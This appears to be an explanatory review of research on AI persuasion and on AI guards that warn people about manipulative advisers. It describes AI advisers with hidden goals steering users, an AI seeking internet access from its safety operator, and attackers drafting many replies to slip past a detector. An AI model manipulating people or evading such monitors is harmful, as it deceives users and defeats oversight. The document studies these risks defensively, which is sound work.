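Tarsney is more optimistic and thinks a defender could sometimes match a more capable attacker. A defender can lead someone towards what they would believe with full information by showing them the information and giving them time. An attacker has to work against people's tendency to move towards those beliefs, and may need to keep certain facts from them permanently. Liars also have to keep their stories consistent, which is easier when telling the truth because true statements never contradict one another. Tarsney points out that most scams fool only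 a tiny fraction of their targets, and that Einstein could not persuade the world to give up nuclear weapons.

These examples come from contests between humans, and Tarsney acknowledges that a hostile AI might need to succeed only once or twice. They also apply best to questions that evidence can settle. The registration date of a trading site might be enough to change the teacher's mind, but no comparable fact will settle an argument about what makes a good life.

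### Why the attacker can't steer a well-informed AI

Christiano supported the idea of discounting with a short derivation. It concerns an AI that acts on its best guess about what its principal would want after good deliberation. It uses three quantities:

- *X* is the judgment the person would reach through idealized deliberation.
- *X'* is the judgment the person actually reaches.
- *X''* is the AI's estimate of *X* after it has observed *X'*.

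Suppose *X* is the amount the teacher would, on reflection, want to lend to her nephew's business. The nephew hopes for a larger loan, so he sends her a message designed to raise *X'*, expecting her AI to take her word for it and raise *X''* too. Christiano claims that if the AI knows everything the nephew knows, including that he sent the message, the nephew cannot push *X''* in any direction he can foresee.

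The reason is a basic rule of probability. A person's best estimate today must equal the average of the estimates they expect to hold tomorrow, because if they expected a higher one they should already have raised today's. Write *K* for everything that the nephew and the AI both know, and E for an average over what might happen. Then:

E[*X''* | *K*] = E[ E[*X* | *K*, *X'*] | *K* ] = E[*X* | *K*]

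The left side is the estimate the nephew expects the AI to reach. The right side is what the AI would estimate before hearing from the teacher. The nephew's message changes what the teacher says, but not what she would conclude under ideal conditions. Sending it also reveals nothing about *X*, because the AI already knows everything the nephew knows. The right side is therefore the same whichever message he picks, and so is the left.

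For example, the AI might initially estimate *X* at $40,000, with a standard deviation of $10,000. The amounts the teacher names usually vary around *X* with the same standard deviation. If she says $60,000 without interference, the AI gives her statement and its initial estimate equal weight and revises its estimate to $50,000.

Now the nephew sends a message that raises the amount people name by $20,000 on average, with a standard deviation of $10,000. The AI subtracts the average effect from the amount she names. It also reduces the weight it gives her statement from a half to a third, because the message adds a third source of variation as large as the other two. If she says $60,000, it now estimates $40,000. If she says $75,000, it estimates $45,000. Its estimate, averaged over everything she might say, is $40,000 with or without the message.

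The change in weight illustrates Christiano's second result. When a message shifts *X'* in a predictable direction, *X'* becomes less informative about *X*, and the AI accounts for that. The nephew can't steer the AI, but he has made it less able to learn what the teacher wants, so someone who only wanted the AI to serve her badly would have partly succeeded.

The derivation also protects only the AI's estimate. The teacher still believes she should lend $60,000, so an AI that acts on $40,000 overrules her. Christiano acknowledged that really deferring to a person is quite different from treating their judgment as evidence, and that nobody has a definition of the ideal process that produces *X*. Other people's views are also evidence about *X*, and an attacker may know things about those people that the defender does not. Christiano suspected that this was Dai's real concern.

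### Dai's optimized conversation

Dai asked Christiano to imagine an attacker who tells an AI to talk to him in the attacker's name, possibly for a very long time. The AI's task is to make Christiano believe a certain religion, ideology or moral theory and start spreading it to his friends, without alerting his guard. He sees an ordinary conversation about philosophy or how people should behave. It may contain a philosophical error that neither he nor his AI can detect. Dai thought detecting it would require knowing which kinds of reasoning reliably lead to the truth about philosophical problems, and nobody has worked that out.

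This attack is hard to catch with any of the three tests. The messages contain no identifiable error, and if the attack succeeds, the target will approve of the result. To judge the effect, the guard would have to know where good philosophical thinking leads. Christiano added that idealized deliberation is probably something people do together. If a person's best thinking includes learning from others, the guard can't assume that person has been harmed whenever they reach a conclusion they wouldn't have reached alone.

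He proposed a simple model of the attack, in which the AI drafts several things that a person might plausibly say and sends the one that best promotes its conclusion. An honest speaker could have sent any one of these replies, but small errors add up when the AI chooses this way every time.

A defender of equal skill can see that each reply favours a particular conclusion. At first it can't tell whether this is chance or manipulation, but after a few replies it should notice that they keep favouring the same one. Christiano preferred looking for this pattern to guessing whether the speaker is malicious. Dai had sketched a filter that models what an uncompromised person would say and flags anything unusual, though he feared that such filters would come to steer moral progress.

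Christiano then identified a weakness in his own answer. The defender can tell which of two replies favours the conclusion more. But it never sees the other natural replies the attacker chose from, so it can't tell whether a reply is *surprisingly* favourable or whether honest discussion of the subject would lead that way too.

### Picking the strongest of eight replies

Suppose each natural reply shifts the listener's belief by a random amount, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. An honest speaker sends whatever comes to mind, so the average shift is zero. If an attacker drafts eight replies and sends the strongest, the average shift is about 1.42.

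One such reply is weak evidence of manipulation, since about one honest reply in 13 is at least that strong. After five replies, the attacker's total averages 7.1. Honest totals average zero, with a standard deviation of √5, or about 2.24, so the attacker's total is about 3.2 standard deviations above that average. Only about one honest conversation in 1,400 would reach a total that high. A guard that knows the natural average can be fairly confident that something is wrong and can discount the replies accordingly.

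An attacker who spreads the same influence over a longer conversation leaves less evidence. Sending the stronger of two drafts shifts the belief by only 0.56 per reply, but after 13 replies the total is 7.3, slightly more than before. That total is only two standard deviations from what chance would produce, and about one honest conversation in fifty would reach it. This helps explain why an attacker might spend two months talking about gardening.

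All these figures assume that the natural average is known to be zero. If the conclusion has good arguments behind it, honest replies might also average 1.42, and a total of 7.1 would then be normal for an honest conversation. The guard has to allow for this. If its estimate of the natural average is still zero, but with a standard deviation of *s*, honest totals after *n* replies have a variance of *n* + *n*²*s*². The table shows how many standard deviations the attacker's average total lies above the expected honest total when the attacker sends the strongest of eight replies.

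| Guard's uncertainty about the natural average (*s*) | After 5 replies | After 20 replies | However long it continues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (the guard knows it) | 3.2 | 6.4 | Grows without limit |
| 0.5 | 2.1 | 2.6 | Never above 2.8 |
| 1 | 1.3 | 1.4 | Never above 1.4 |

In the bottom row, the guard could monitor replies for years without finding grounds for suspicion. More replies would let it estimate their average of 1.42 more precisely, but not determine whether that average results from selection or a good case.

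Assuming a figure for the average doesn't solve the guard's problem either. If it assumes that honest replies average zero when they really average 1, then after ten replies an honest speaker's total is 10, which is also about 3.2 standard deviations from the total the guard would expect by chance. The guard would treat someone with a good argument much as it treats the attacker. If it instead assumes an average of 1.42 when the true average is zero, the attacker gets through.

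Replies also vary less in strength when an attacker always sends the strongest of eight candidates, with a standard deviation of about 0.61, compared with 1 for natural replies. This is weak evidence over five replies, since about one honest conversation in six would look as uniform. It becomes much stronger over dozens of replies, but only if the guard knows how much natural replies vary. An attacker can also hide the pattern by sending a weaker reply now and then.

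The guard could instead draft some natural replies itself and measure their average. This works if the guard is as good as the attacker at imagining what an honest speaker would say. Christiano concluded that the problem arises only when the right answer depends on things that other people know and the listener and their AI do not, or when the listener wants to defer to a process that includes other people. These cases include much moral and political discussion, where people talk largely because they don't already have the answer. Learning the average from public debate is also risky because, as Tarsney warns, AI can imitate a great many people online and give a false impression of what people think.

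The teacher's case is easier. Honest friends rarely recommend trading sites registered eleven days ago, and her guard can use that fact without a theory of the good life. Past cases of this kind of fraud give a reasonable estimate of what is normal, and the parity argument holds up fairly well as long as the guard has enough information about the person it protects.

Christiano thought that, as a fallback, people could postpone most of their moral deliberation until the dangerous period was over, and meanwhile tell their AIs not to treat untrusted messages as evidence about what is good. He was less sure that they would do this, since they might keep arguing on the internet and tell their AIs not to protect them from what they encountered there.

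## How AI guards against persuasion are trained and tested

If the parity argument is right, a guard about as capable as a manipulator should be able to recognize what the manipulator is doing. In 2026 several research groups built guards and tested them on people. These guards all give warnings and leave the decision to the person, so the experiments cover only the lower levels of control. How much such warnings matter depends on how persuasive AI is, and the results of two large studies from the same year appear to conflict on that question.

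### How persuasive AI is

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with human persuaders in 18,978 text conversations. In most of them, a participant rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it with a persuader for about 14 minutes and then rated it again. A control group chatted about a nonpolitical topic. The human persuaders ranged from randomly chosen online workers to professional fundraisers and 56 elite debaters, four of them former world champions. The researchers paid the debaters to prepare and offered prizes of up to £1,000.

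Compared with the control chat, the AI moved people's ratings by about 14 points, the debaters by 8.3 and the fundraisers by 6.9. The debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half, while the AI produced 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had spent eight hours studying how it beat them.

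The advantage seems to come from the amount of information. Hackenburg and colleagues counted about 37 checkable claims in a typical conversation with the unrestricted AI and about 12 with the restricted one. Persuaders who made more claims changed more minds, and the total number of claims predicted their success better than the number of accurate ones. Listeners who heard a larger share of false claims were hardly any more likely to think their partner had made things up.

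This suggests that a guard could protect someone without recognizing manipulation, by delivering a stranger's messages slowly and in shortened form. But the restricted AI still moved people by nearly 10 points, so the limit would remove less than a third of the effect. It would also hinder honest people who have a lot to explain.

The AI also persuaded people to give away money. In the last of the four experiments, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI raised the average donation by 21 pence compared with the control chat, while fundraisers from a firm that had worked for the charity for years raised it by 7 pence.

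When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months after the political conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. Many of the same researchers had reported in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) that 36% to 42% of the effect remained after one month. A swindler needs the effect to last only until the victim has paid, but someone who wants to change a person's values has to keep persuading them.

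In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Kalla (2026) tested slow, covert persuasion on 3,160 people. Some used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. Others used an ordinary chatbot, and some of these then had one openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks with the covert chatbot moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, these shifts amount to 1 and 21 percentage points.

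Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot can't force its users to sit through a political argument. In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) points out that every political campaign and intelligence agency can now use AI that out-argues experts, yet there is no evidence of it working outside studies. This is a fair challenge, although successful covert persuasion would leave little evidence.

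The two experiments are compatible because Hackenburg and colleagues measured how an AI affects people who are giving it their full attention, while Kalla tested one that had to wait for an opening. An attacker's main difficulty is therefore getting the person to engage. The retired teacher's friend did this by being good company, and could bring up investing whenever the moment seemed right, a freedom Kalla's chatbot didn't have. The chatbot's failure to change political opinions is reassuring about elections, but it is weak evidence that a friend who needs only one bank transfer would also fail.

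False beliefs are somewhat easier to repair. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with an AI that argued for or against it. The AI could substantially raise belief as well as lower it, and people who heard the case for the conspiracy rated it as more informative than others rated the case against. But a later correction reversed the increase in belief. A guard that misses a false claim can still correct the belief afterwards, though this helps little if the person has already acted on it.

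### The warden experiment

In *LLM Wardens*, Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues (2026) tested a guard on people while an AI was trying to mislead them. Their "warden" is a second language model that reads the conversation between a person and an AI adviser. After each of the adviser's messages, it stays silent or sends the person a private note of two or three sentences with one concrete suggestion. It cannot block anything or see the adviser's private reasoning. The adviser was Google's Gemini 3 Flash, and the warden was the older and weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash.

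The 120 participants each chose between two job candidates, decided which files a coding assistant could open, picked a strategy to present to a company's board and invested in one of three funds. Each participant had two honest advisers and two with a hidden goal, such as selling the fund with the highest broker's fee. Some participants had a warden throughout and the rest had none.

The dishonest advisers got the decision they wanted 65.4% of the time without a warden and 30.4% of the time with one. The reduction was 45 percentage points for the investment, 39 for the files and 38 for the board strategy. For hiring it was 19 points, which could be due to chance.

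Hiring may be harder for a guard because it depends more on judgment. A warden can check a fund's expected return with arithmetic, but no calculation settles which of two people would do a job better. The warden also did badly on hiring when the adviser was honest, since it often mistook ordinary discussion of the candidates' strengths and weaknesses for steering. One scenario can't establish much, but the result fits Wei Dai's worry about philosophical conversation, which would predict weaker protection and more false alarms as the right answer becomes harder to check.

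The warden also made people more suspicious of honest advisers, and those with a warden made the right decision 8.6 percentage points less often after talking to one. The investment scenario shows how this happened. In one conversation, a dishonest broker kept pushing a fund called Harbor after the user had worked out that another fund, Anchor, had the higher expected return. The warden sensibly told the user to stick to the calculation. In another, an honest broker favoured Anchor, but the warden warned that the broker's leading question was meant to guide the user's answer.

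A manipulator who knows more about the victim should be harder to guard against. Wachowiak and colleagues gave some of the dishonest advisers the user's personality scores and answers to a short quiz about computers and investing. This made no significant difference, but the estimates ranged from 19 points less success in one scenario to 20 points more in another, so the experiment was too small to show whether such information helps. Personality scores are also much less useful to a swindler than knowing that the teacher's sister is dying.

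### Guards weaker than the attacker

To test more combinations of models, Wachowiak and colleagues replaced the human participants with language models and ran 16,212 conversations in 14 scenarios. The new scenarios included a salesperson overselling to a charity and an AI asking its safety operator for internet access. Attackers succeeded in 34.7% of the conversations without a warden and 12.3% of those with one.

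The researchers then kept the strongest model in a family as the attacker and varied the warden's ability. A warden no more capable than the simulated victim cut the attacker's success rate to 13.5%, and one as capable as the attacker cut it to 10.8%. Most of the benefit came from having any warden at all, which is a better result than the parity argument requires.

However, the attackers were weaker than they could have been. They were instructed to keep replies to two to four sentences, and Hackenburg and colleagues found that an AI loses its advantage over expert humans when it has to write briefly and slowly. The warden never had to deal with a flood of 37 claims. The researchers had also already classed a decision in each scenario as right, so the warden did not need to work out what a particular person would want on reflection.

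Simulated victims also followed the warden's advice against dishonest advisers far more closely than the human participants did, and Wachowiak and colleagues warn against using them to estimate human susceptibility. The simulations are more useful for comparing designs. Attackers' success was 23 points lower with a warden that explained what was wrong than with one that could only announce a risk. Simply telling the victim to be sceptical also worked quite well, though several wardens did better.

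### When and how to warn people

*AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2026) found no sign that a warning that interrupts people and makes them think works better than one they can dismiss, contrary to its prediction. In the study, 150 people used a chatbot to plan a week in Paris and research a presentation. At ten points the chatbot followed a script to manipulate them, for instance by flattering them, favouring a product or claiming to have human memories. A separate model checked each message, and when it detected manipulation, a cartoon dog beside the chat barked and showed a question about what the chatbot had just written.

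People with no guard followed the chatbot's manipulative suggestions 71.7% of the time, compared with 53.7% for people who saw the dog's warnings and could dismiss them. The difference was clearest for one choice of hotel, where half of the unguarded group picked the lower-rated, more expensive hotel that the chatbot praised, compared with 13% of the group with dismissable warnings.

Another group had to write a reply to each warning before continuing. They followed 63.0% of the suggestions, which was not reliably different from either the unguarded group or the group that could dismiss the warnings. Two more groups read a briefing about manipulation beforehand and followed about 60%, also not reliably different from the unguarded group. Poonsiriwong and colleagues suggest that writing a reply may take attention away from the message that needs scrutiny. With only 30 people in each group,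 they could not tell whether requiring a reply does harm or just adds nothing.

Participants could flag any suspicious message, but 80% never flagged a manipulative one, and the group with the successful warnings flagged about as few as the unguarded group. Those warnings changed what people did without making them more aware of why, so it is hard to evaluate a guard by asking its users. Users' opinions of an adviser are only slightly informative. In the experiment by Sabour and colleagues, most people called even the manipulative advisers helpful. The honest one did only somewhat better, at 97.5% for the financial decisions, according to Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026).

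A warning can also work without a detector. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) gave some of their 3,208 American participants a short notice before a political conversation with an AI. The notice explained that people can instruct a language model to persuade or manipulate, and that the model may present only one side of an issue. On average, the notice roughly halved the change in people's views. In one of the two experiments, also telling some participants which way the AI would argue added no detectable protection. The warnings did not significantly lower people's trust in AI generally.

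A notice like this is very easy to add, but it warns people against good arguments as well as manipulation. Orchinik and Rand chose political issues with reasonable arguments on both sides, so their notice may have kept some participants from being persuaded by good arguments. Some evidence suggests that accurate persuasion can still work after a warning. In *Just the Facts* (2026), an experiment on talking people out of conspiracy theories, participants who knew the AI would try to persuade them changed their minds about as much as those who didn't know. But the two studies also used different notices, and being told that an AI will argue a case is less alarming than being told that it may mislead.

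### What perfect detection would achieve

In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Rogers and colleagues (2026) reported the largest effect of any guard in these experiments. Their interface, DISARM, labels each manipulative reply by the kind of pressure it applies. Users can click on a reply to see the manipulative wording highlighted, an explanation of how it might influence them and the hidden motive behind it. They can also open a summary of the chatbot's conduct over the whole conversation. An interruption after the chatbot's third reply introduces these features, and after that users can choose whether to look at the details.

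The 488 participants asked for advice from a chatbot that was secretly promoting a harmful belief, such as that they should take high risks with their money. Their agreement with the belief rose by 15.3 points out of 100 without DISARM and by 3.3 points with it, a 78% smaller increase. DISARM also lowered their opinion of the chatbot, especially of its ethics and intentions, and, to a lesser extent, their willingness to act on its advice. They went along with the chatbot in about 40% of their messages and challenged its motives in fewer than 5%.

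Before each reply, the chatbot wrote a plan stating which tactic and motive it would use, and DISARM read this plan instead of detecting the manipulation itself. Real swindlers will not supply such a plan, so the experiment measures how much a guard could help if its detection were nearly perfect.

Smith and colleagues also tried to identify the tactics from the conversation alone. Two of the researchers and a language model labelled the same 100 replies. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the two researchers scored between 0.35 and 0.49 with each other. The model scored between 0.01 and 0.11 with them, little better than chance, and the team dropped this approach.

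AI Watchdog's detector seemed to do much better. During the experiment it agreed with the script about 80% of the time, and two human coders scored 0.78 for agreement with each other on whether a message was manipulative. But the detector's task was easier. Poonsiriwong and colleagues used five broad categories, whereas Smith and colleagues had 17 tactics to distinguish. The detector's instructions also closely matched those that produced the manipulation. For example, the chatbot's script called for a compliment such as "that's a really smart way to approach it", and the detector's instructions gave "That's the smartest approach!" as an example of flattery. Smith and colleagues had also made their chatbot subtler, and so more like a patient swindler, after people in a pilot study saw through it.

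### The cost of false alarms

The warden does very well in an experiment where half of the advisers are dishonest, but its net effect could be harmful in ordinary life, where the proportion is presumably much lower. Suppose people have 10,000 conversations with AI advisers and 1% of them are manipulative. In those 100 conversations, the warden lowers the attackers' success by 35 percentage points, which prevents about 35 bad decisions. In the other 9,900, it lowers the share of good decisions by 8.6 points, which means about 850 fewer good decisions.

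If a bad decision prevented and a good decision lost matter equally, the guard breaks even when the manipulative share *p* satisfies

0.35 × *p* = 0.086 × (1 − *p*)

which gives *p* = 0.086 / 0.436, or just under 20%. When manipulation is rarer than that, the warden is still worthwhile if the decisions it prevents are costly enough. The last column of the table shows how many times worse a manipulated decision must be than a lost good one for the benefits to equal the costs.

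| Share of conversations that are manipulative | Bad decisions prevented per 10,000 | Good decisions lost per 10,000 | Relative cost needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 35 | 851 | 24 times |
| 5% | 175 | 817 | 4.7 times |
| 20% | 700 | 688 | About equal |
| 50% (as in the experiment) | 1,750 | 430 | A quarter |

A guard against fraud can easily pass this test. If it saves people from losing $50,000 but occasionally makes someone miss a bargain worth $500, it is worth having even when only 1% of conversations are manipulative. The same guard is much harder to justify for choosing a job candidate, where a mistake in either direction does about the same harm.

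The figure of 850 probably overstates the harm, because some of the "lost" decisions were reasonable caution. When an honest coding assistant asked for access to a folder, people with a warden were less willing to grant it. But Wachowiak and colleagues found in the transcripts that these people usually offered something narrower, such as uploading the particular file or pasting in the text. The assistant could still do its job, and many security experts would approve. For the board strategy, people with a warden chose the better option more often even when the adviser was honest. The real losses were in the hiring and investment decisions, where the warden reinforced some people's existing wish to avoid the worst outcome, even when that meant a lower expected return.

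If half of the lost decisions were harmless, the break-even point would fall from 20% to about 11%. The 8.6-point figure is also uncertain because it comes from only about 240 conversations with honest advisers. The wardens did worse on this measure in the simulations, where they reduced attackers' success by 22.3 points and good decisions by 14.8, which puts the break-even point near 40%.

A guard can improve these odds by watching only the conversations where manipulation is common. For example, it might stay silent until someone the teacher has never met in person mentions an investment. But attackers may move to whatever it ignores. Google's call detection already has this weakness because it leaves out calls from a person's contacts.

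In the group that could dismiss its warnings, AI Watchdog's detector missed about 1.3 of the 10 scripted manipulations and raised about 4 false alarms over the 18 other messages. If only one message in 100 were manipulative, the same error rates would produce roughly 25 false warnings for every correct one. People stop paying attention to warnings they see often, so a guard with this many false alarms would soon have less effect on both good and bad decisions. Poonsiriwong and colleagues can't tell how much good advice their participants rejected, because every participant talked to the manipulative chatbot.

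### Training a guard on new attacks

The warden and AI Watchdog's detector are both general-purpose models that follow written instructions, and neither was trained for the job. Wachowiak and colleagues hope to reduce false alarms with better instructions or further training, but training a guard requires many correctly labelled examples of manipulation. The poor agreement between the two researchers who labelled DISARM's conversations shows that correct labelling may be difficult.

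Labelling messages by their effects on people would avoid some of this difficulty. It would also fit a 2023 proposal by the AI researcher Tom Davidson to train AIs to find manipulation techniques so that defenders can harden their systems against them. Security teams do something similar when they break into their own networks to find weak points.

Such training could be a repeated contest. Developers would reward one model for steering people towards choices they would reject on reflection, train a guard on the conversations where it succeeded, and then pit the first model against the improved guard again. In principle, the guard would learn to recognize techniques that no swindler has used yet, including unnamed ones. That would help against attackers like Sabour and colleagues' agents, which did not need textbook tactics to succeed.

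The objection is that the findings are dangerous. Unlike a software flaw, a weakness in the human mind can't be fixed with an update. If a new technique leaked, it would work on everyone without a guard trained to catch it. The attacking model would be even more dangerous, since anyone who stole it could use it immediately.

Developers could keep the attacking model private and release only the guard. They could also train the guard on simulated people, but the results would be safer largely because they would be less useful. Wachowiak and colleagues found that no single language model predicted well how humans would decide, so a technique that works in simulation may fail on people, and a guard trained on it may learn to detect the wrong thing. Researchers therefore need to test manipulation on people to learn what works on them. The experiments described here used short conversations and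 mostly made-up decisions, and the researchers who used hidden manipulation told participants about it afterwards. It would be much harder to justify a study that spent two months gaining someone's trust to test whether they would hand over their savings.

The value of Davidson's proposal therefore depends mainly on how soon attackers would find the same techniques without help. If they would find them soon, the search gives defenders time to prepare, but searching for a technique that would otherwise have stayed unknown for years creates the threat. The case for the proposal is strongest for fraud, where criminals are already experimenting and have a strong incentive to continue.

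### What the experiments leave out

None of the guard experiments described here included an attacker trained to get past the guard. The warden's attackers were not even told to avoid detection by a guard. An attacker with a copy of the guard could draft several replies and choose among them, as Christiano's imagined manipulator does, after discarding any that set off an alarm.

AI Watchdog's error rate gives a rough idea of how much an attacker might gain by writing several drafts. Its detector missed about one scripted manipulation in eight. If its mistakes on different drafts were independent, at least one of eight manipulative drafts would get past it about two times in three. With twenty drafts, the chance would be 93%. Real drafts would resemble one another, so the true figures are probably lower, but a language model can write twenty drafts in seconds.

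The experiments with guards were also short. The longest had two tasks and 28 chatbot messages in all, and none of them shows that a warning can counter a friendship that has lasted two months. Kalla's experiment lasted long enough to test this but had no guard. The warden's scenarios all had an answer that the researchers could mark as right, so they left out arguments about politics and how to live, where the parity argument is weakest.

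Of these gaps, the lack of a trained attacker would be the easiest to fix, at least in simulation, because the warden's test scenarios are public and the model behind AI Watchdog's detector is free to download. Real attackers can also download that model and practice against it. Keeping a guard's model secret would make such practice harder, but outsiders would then have more difficulty checking whom the guard serves.

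## Checking claims and sources for the reader

A guard can help its principal by checking whether the evidence supports what they read. This is information auditing. It ignores the sender's intentions, so the guard doesn't have to decide whether anyone is manipulating the principal.

Suppose the retired teacher takes a sleeping tablet and sees a post claiming that it doubles the risk of dementia. The author may be a frightened daughter or someone who sells herbal sleep remedies, and a guard that screens for manipulation has to guess which. An auditing guard reaches the same answer either way, because the tablet's effects don't depend on who wrote the post. It also needs much less information about the teacher than the parity argument requires. And an attacker who drafts a thousand versions of a false claim gains less, since better wording doesn't improve the evidence.

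Auditing becomes harder when every statement is true. "People who take this tablet develop dementia at twice the rate of people who don't" could be an accurate report of a study and still mislead her. If early dementia disturbs sleep, some people will start taking the tablet because they are already ill. To catch this, the guard has to notice what the message leaves out and judge which omissions matter. For that, the guard again needs something like Tarsney's standard: what she would believe if she had all the relevant information. Checking one fact at a time is also a weak defence against the long, one-sided arguments that worked so well in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments.

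### Auditing a claim about a medicine

The post the teacher sees and the figures that follow are invented. The post reads, "Sleeping pill taken by millions DOUBLES dementia risk, study of 40,000 finds. Doctors stay silent."

The guard first extracts the claims it can check: that there is a study of 40,000 people, that it found a doubling, and that the tablet is the cause. It tells her that the remark about doctors is too vague to test. Language models can do this extraction in bulk. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* used one to extract 466,769 checkable claims from the conversations in its experiments, and two professional fact-checkers tested the model's work on 198 messages.

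Next, the guard traces the claim to its origin. The post links to a news site, which rewrote a press release about a scientific paper. According to the paper, 2% of people on the tablet developed dementia over eight years, compared with 1% of other people. The news site cut the paper's warning that poor sleep can be an early symptom of dementia.

Tracing a claim often leads to an earlier fact-check. In *Manual fact-checking is over*, Mike Caulfield (2026), who has spent eight years building automated fact-checkers, describes having an AI agent check 82 photographs from the social network X overnight. Many of its answers drew on older fact-checks, including some of the same picture from ten years earlier. He judged the results far beyond what even one person in a thousand could do.

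The guard then looks for independent evidence, meaning studies of other patients rather than more articles about the same ones. It finds two more studies, which both left out anyone who developed dementia within five years of starting the tablet and found almost no difference.

The account that posted the claim was wrong in 30 of its last 40 posts about health. That record would matter if the guard had nothing else to go on. Once the guard has the paper, it can better judge the claim by how often findings of this kind hold up. Suppose one in ten alarming first reports about a medicine holds up.

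The guard can now estimate the probability that the tablet really doubles the risk. A study like the first would find a doubling 90% of the time if the tablet does double the risk, and might still find one 30% of the time if it doesn't, because of the sleep problem. The finding therefore triples the odds that the doubling is real. Each later study had a 20% chance of finding almost no difference if the doubling is real and an 80% chance if it isn't, so each one divides the odds by four.

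| Evidence | Odds that the tablet doubles the risk | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Record of similar first reports | 1 to 9 | 10% |
| First study finds a doubling | 1 to 3 | 25% |
| Second study finds almost no difference | 1 to 12 | 8% |
| Third study finds almost no difference | 1 to 48 | 2% |

The guard reports that the study exists and found a doubling, but puts the chance that the tablet doubles her risk at only about 2%. It gives its reasons and shows her the passage that the news site cut. A plain label of "false" would be wrong about two of the three claims.

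A probability also shows how unlikely a claim is to be true, which readers may find hard to judge alone. In *Intellectual Humility as a Cognitive Filter for AI-Generated Health Misinformation*, Rządeczka, Wodziński and colleagues (2026) asked 99 Polish students to rate the credibility of health advice from an AI. Accurate advice averaged 5.3 out of 7 and mild pseudoscience 3.7. Wilder claims about muscles realigning the nerves with electromagnetic fields averaged 3.4, which was not reliably lower than the score for mild pseudoscience.

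### Tools for parts of the audit

Forethought has sketched several tools that would do parts of this work for anyone reading online. They sit at the lowest level of control.

Provenance tracing would let a reader see at once where a claim or figure came from and how robust it is. This is probably the easiest of the tools to trust, because the reader can check whether the claim or figure really came from the sources the tool identifies.

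Reliability tracking would show how accurate someone's past statements on a topic have been, and add a warning if the record is bad. But a new account has no record, and a patient swindler could build a good one. Keeping separate records for each topic helps, because a year of sound gardening tips would then not make an investment scheme look more reliable.

Rhetoric highlighting would flag sentences that are persuasive but misleading, or that misrepresent the work they cite. It is the tool aimed most directly at true but misleading statements. A tool can check for misquotation by comparing a sentence with the paper it cites, but human labellers often disagree about whether an accurate sentence is misleading.

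Forethought also imagines "community notes for everything", in which potentially misleading content anywhere on the internet would come with context that a large proportion of readers find helpful. Forethought's *AI tools for collective epistemics* adds a "pedantic mode" for AI systems, in which they avoid statements that are even ambiguously misleading. A guard could use this mode when it summarizes evidence for other people.

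### How AI fact-checks affect readers

An early experiment on AI fact-checking had poor results. In *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2023) showed 40 political headlines, half of them true, to 2,159 Americans. Some participants also saw fact-checks by ChatGPT 3.5, which correctly identified 18 of the 20 false headlines. Of the 20 true headlines, it labeled only 3 as true and 4 as false, and gave uncertain answers for the other 13.

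The researchers measured discernment, the share of true headlines people believed minus the share of false ones. It was 4.5 points lower among people who had to see the AI's checks, a difference that could be due to chance. But there was a clear drop, of almost 13 points, in belief in the true headlines the AI had called false. Fact-checks written by humans raised discernment by 18 points, mostly because people believed more of the true headlines.

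The main problem seems to have been the model. *Beyond AI advice* (2026), which reanalyses the data, puts its accuracy at 52% when "unsure" counts as an error, about the same as a coin toss. Later experiments with better checks had better results. In *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (2026), AI fact-checkers that labelled headlines correctly raised trust in true news and lowered it in false news, among both liberals and conservatives. Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026), in *@Grok Is This True?*, tested AI fact-checks on 1,592 Americans and found effects about as large as those of professional fact-checks. Participants' reactions split along party lines when they knew that a check came from Grok, the AI model built into X, but not when they knew it came from Perplexity, a rival.

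An AI checker's usefulness therefore depends largely on how often it is right. This is hard to measure because professional fact-checkers disagree with one another. On 188 posts from X, Grok 3 agreed with a professional fact-checker 57.9% of the time, while the professionals agreed with one another 59.3% of the time. Grok and Perplexity directly contradicted each other on 13.6% of the posts that both rated.

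Two tests from August 2026 had different results. *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026) reports that popular chatbots mostly debunked false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia, and did so better than search engines. The AI summaries that appear above search results did worse. The British fact-checking charity Full Fact (2026) found that several models repeated false claims circulating online, both before and after the charity published its own checks. The failures after publication are more worrying because a correction was already public, whereas the models may have had little to find before then.

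A guard should confirm true claims as well as debunk false ones, because otherwise the teacher would doubt many things that are true. In *Fact-check?*, Wack and Warren (2026) collected 47,899 requests to Grok to verify posts on X. Among the posts that received a clear verdict, Grok judged 51.4% to be true. The figure depends on Grok's accuracy, but a Perplexity model agreed with most of the true and false verdicts in a sample. Wack and Warren also cite an analysis of 67 experimental papers, which found that people are worse at recognizing true news than false news.

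### Context notes on public posts

Community Notes, which adds context to posts on X, is the closest existing system to Forethought's notes on everything. Volunteers propose short notes with sources and rate one another's proposals. A note appears under a post only if people who usually disagree with each other rate it helpful. Since September 2025, AI programs have also been able to propose notes, but only people's ratings decide which ones appear.

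AI has quickly taken over much of the writing. Indicator, a publication that covers digital deception, put AI's share of displayed notes at about 11% in December 2025 and 18% in early January. By June 2026, a single AI writer run by X's team accounted for 52%, according to Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*. The number of notes displayed each day has risen by 86% since AI writers arrived. People still cover things that AI misses, since AI had proposed no note for 30% of the posts with a displayed note.

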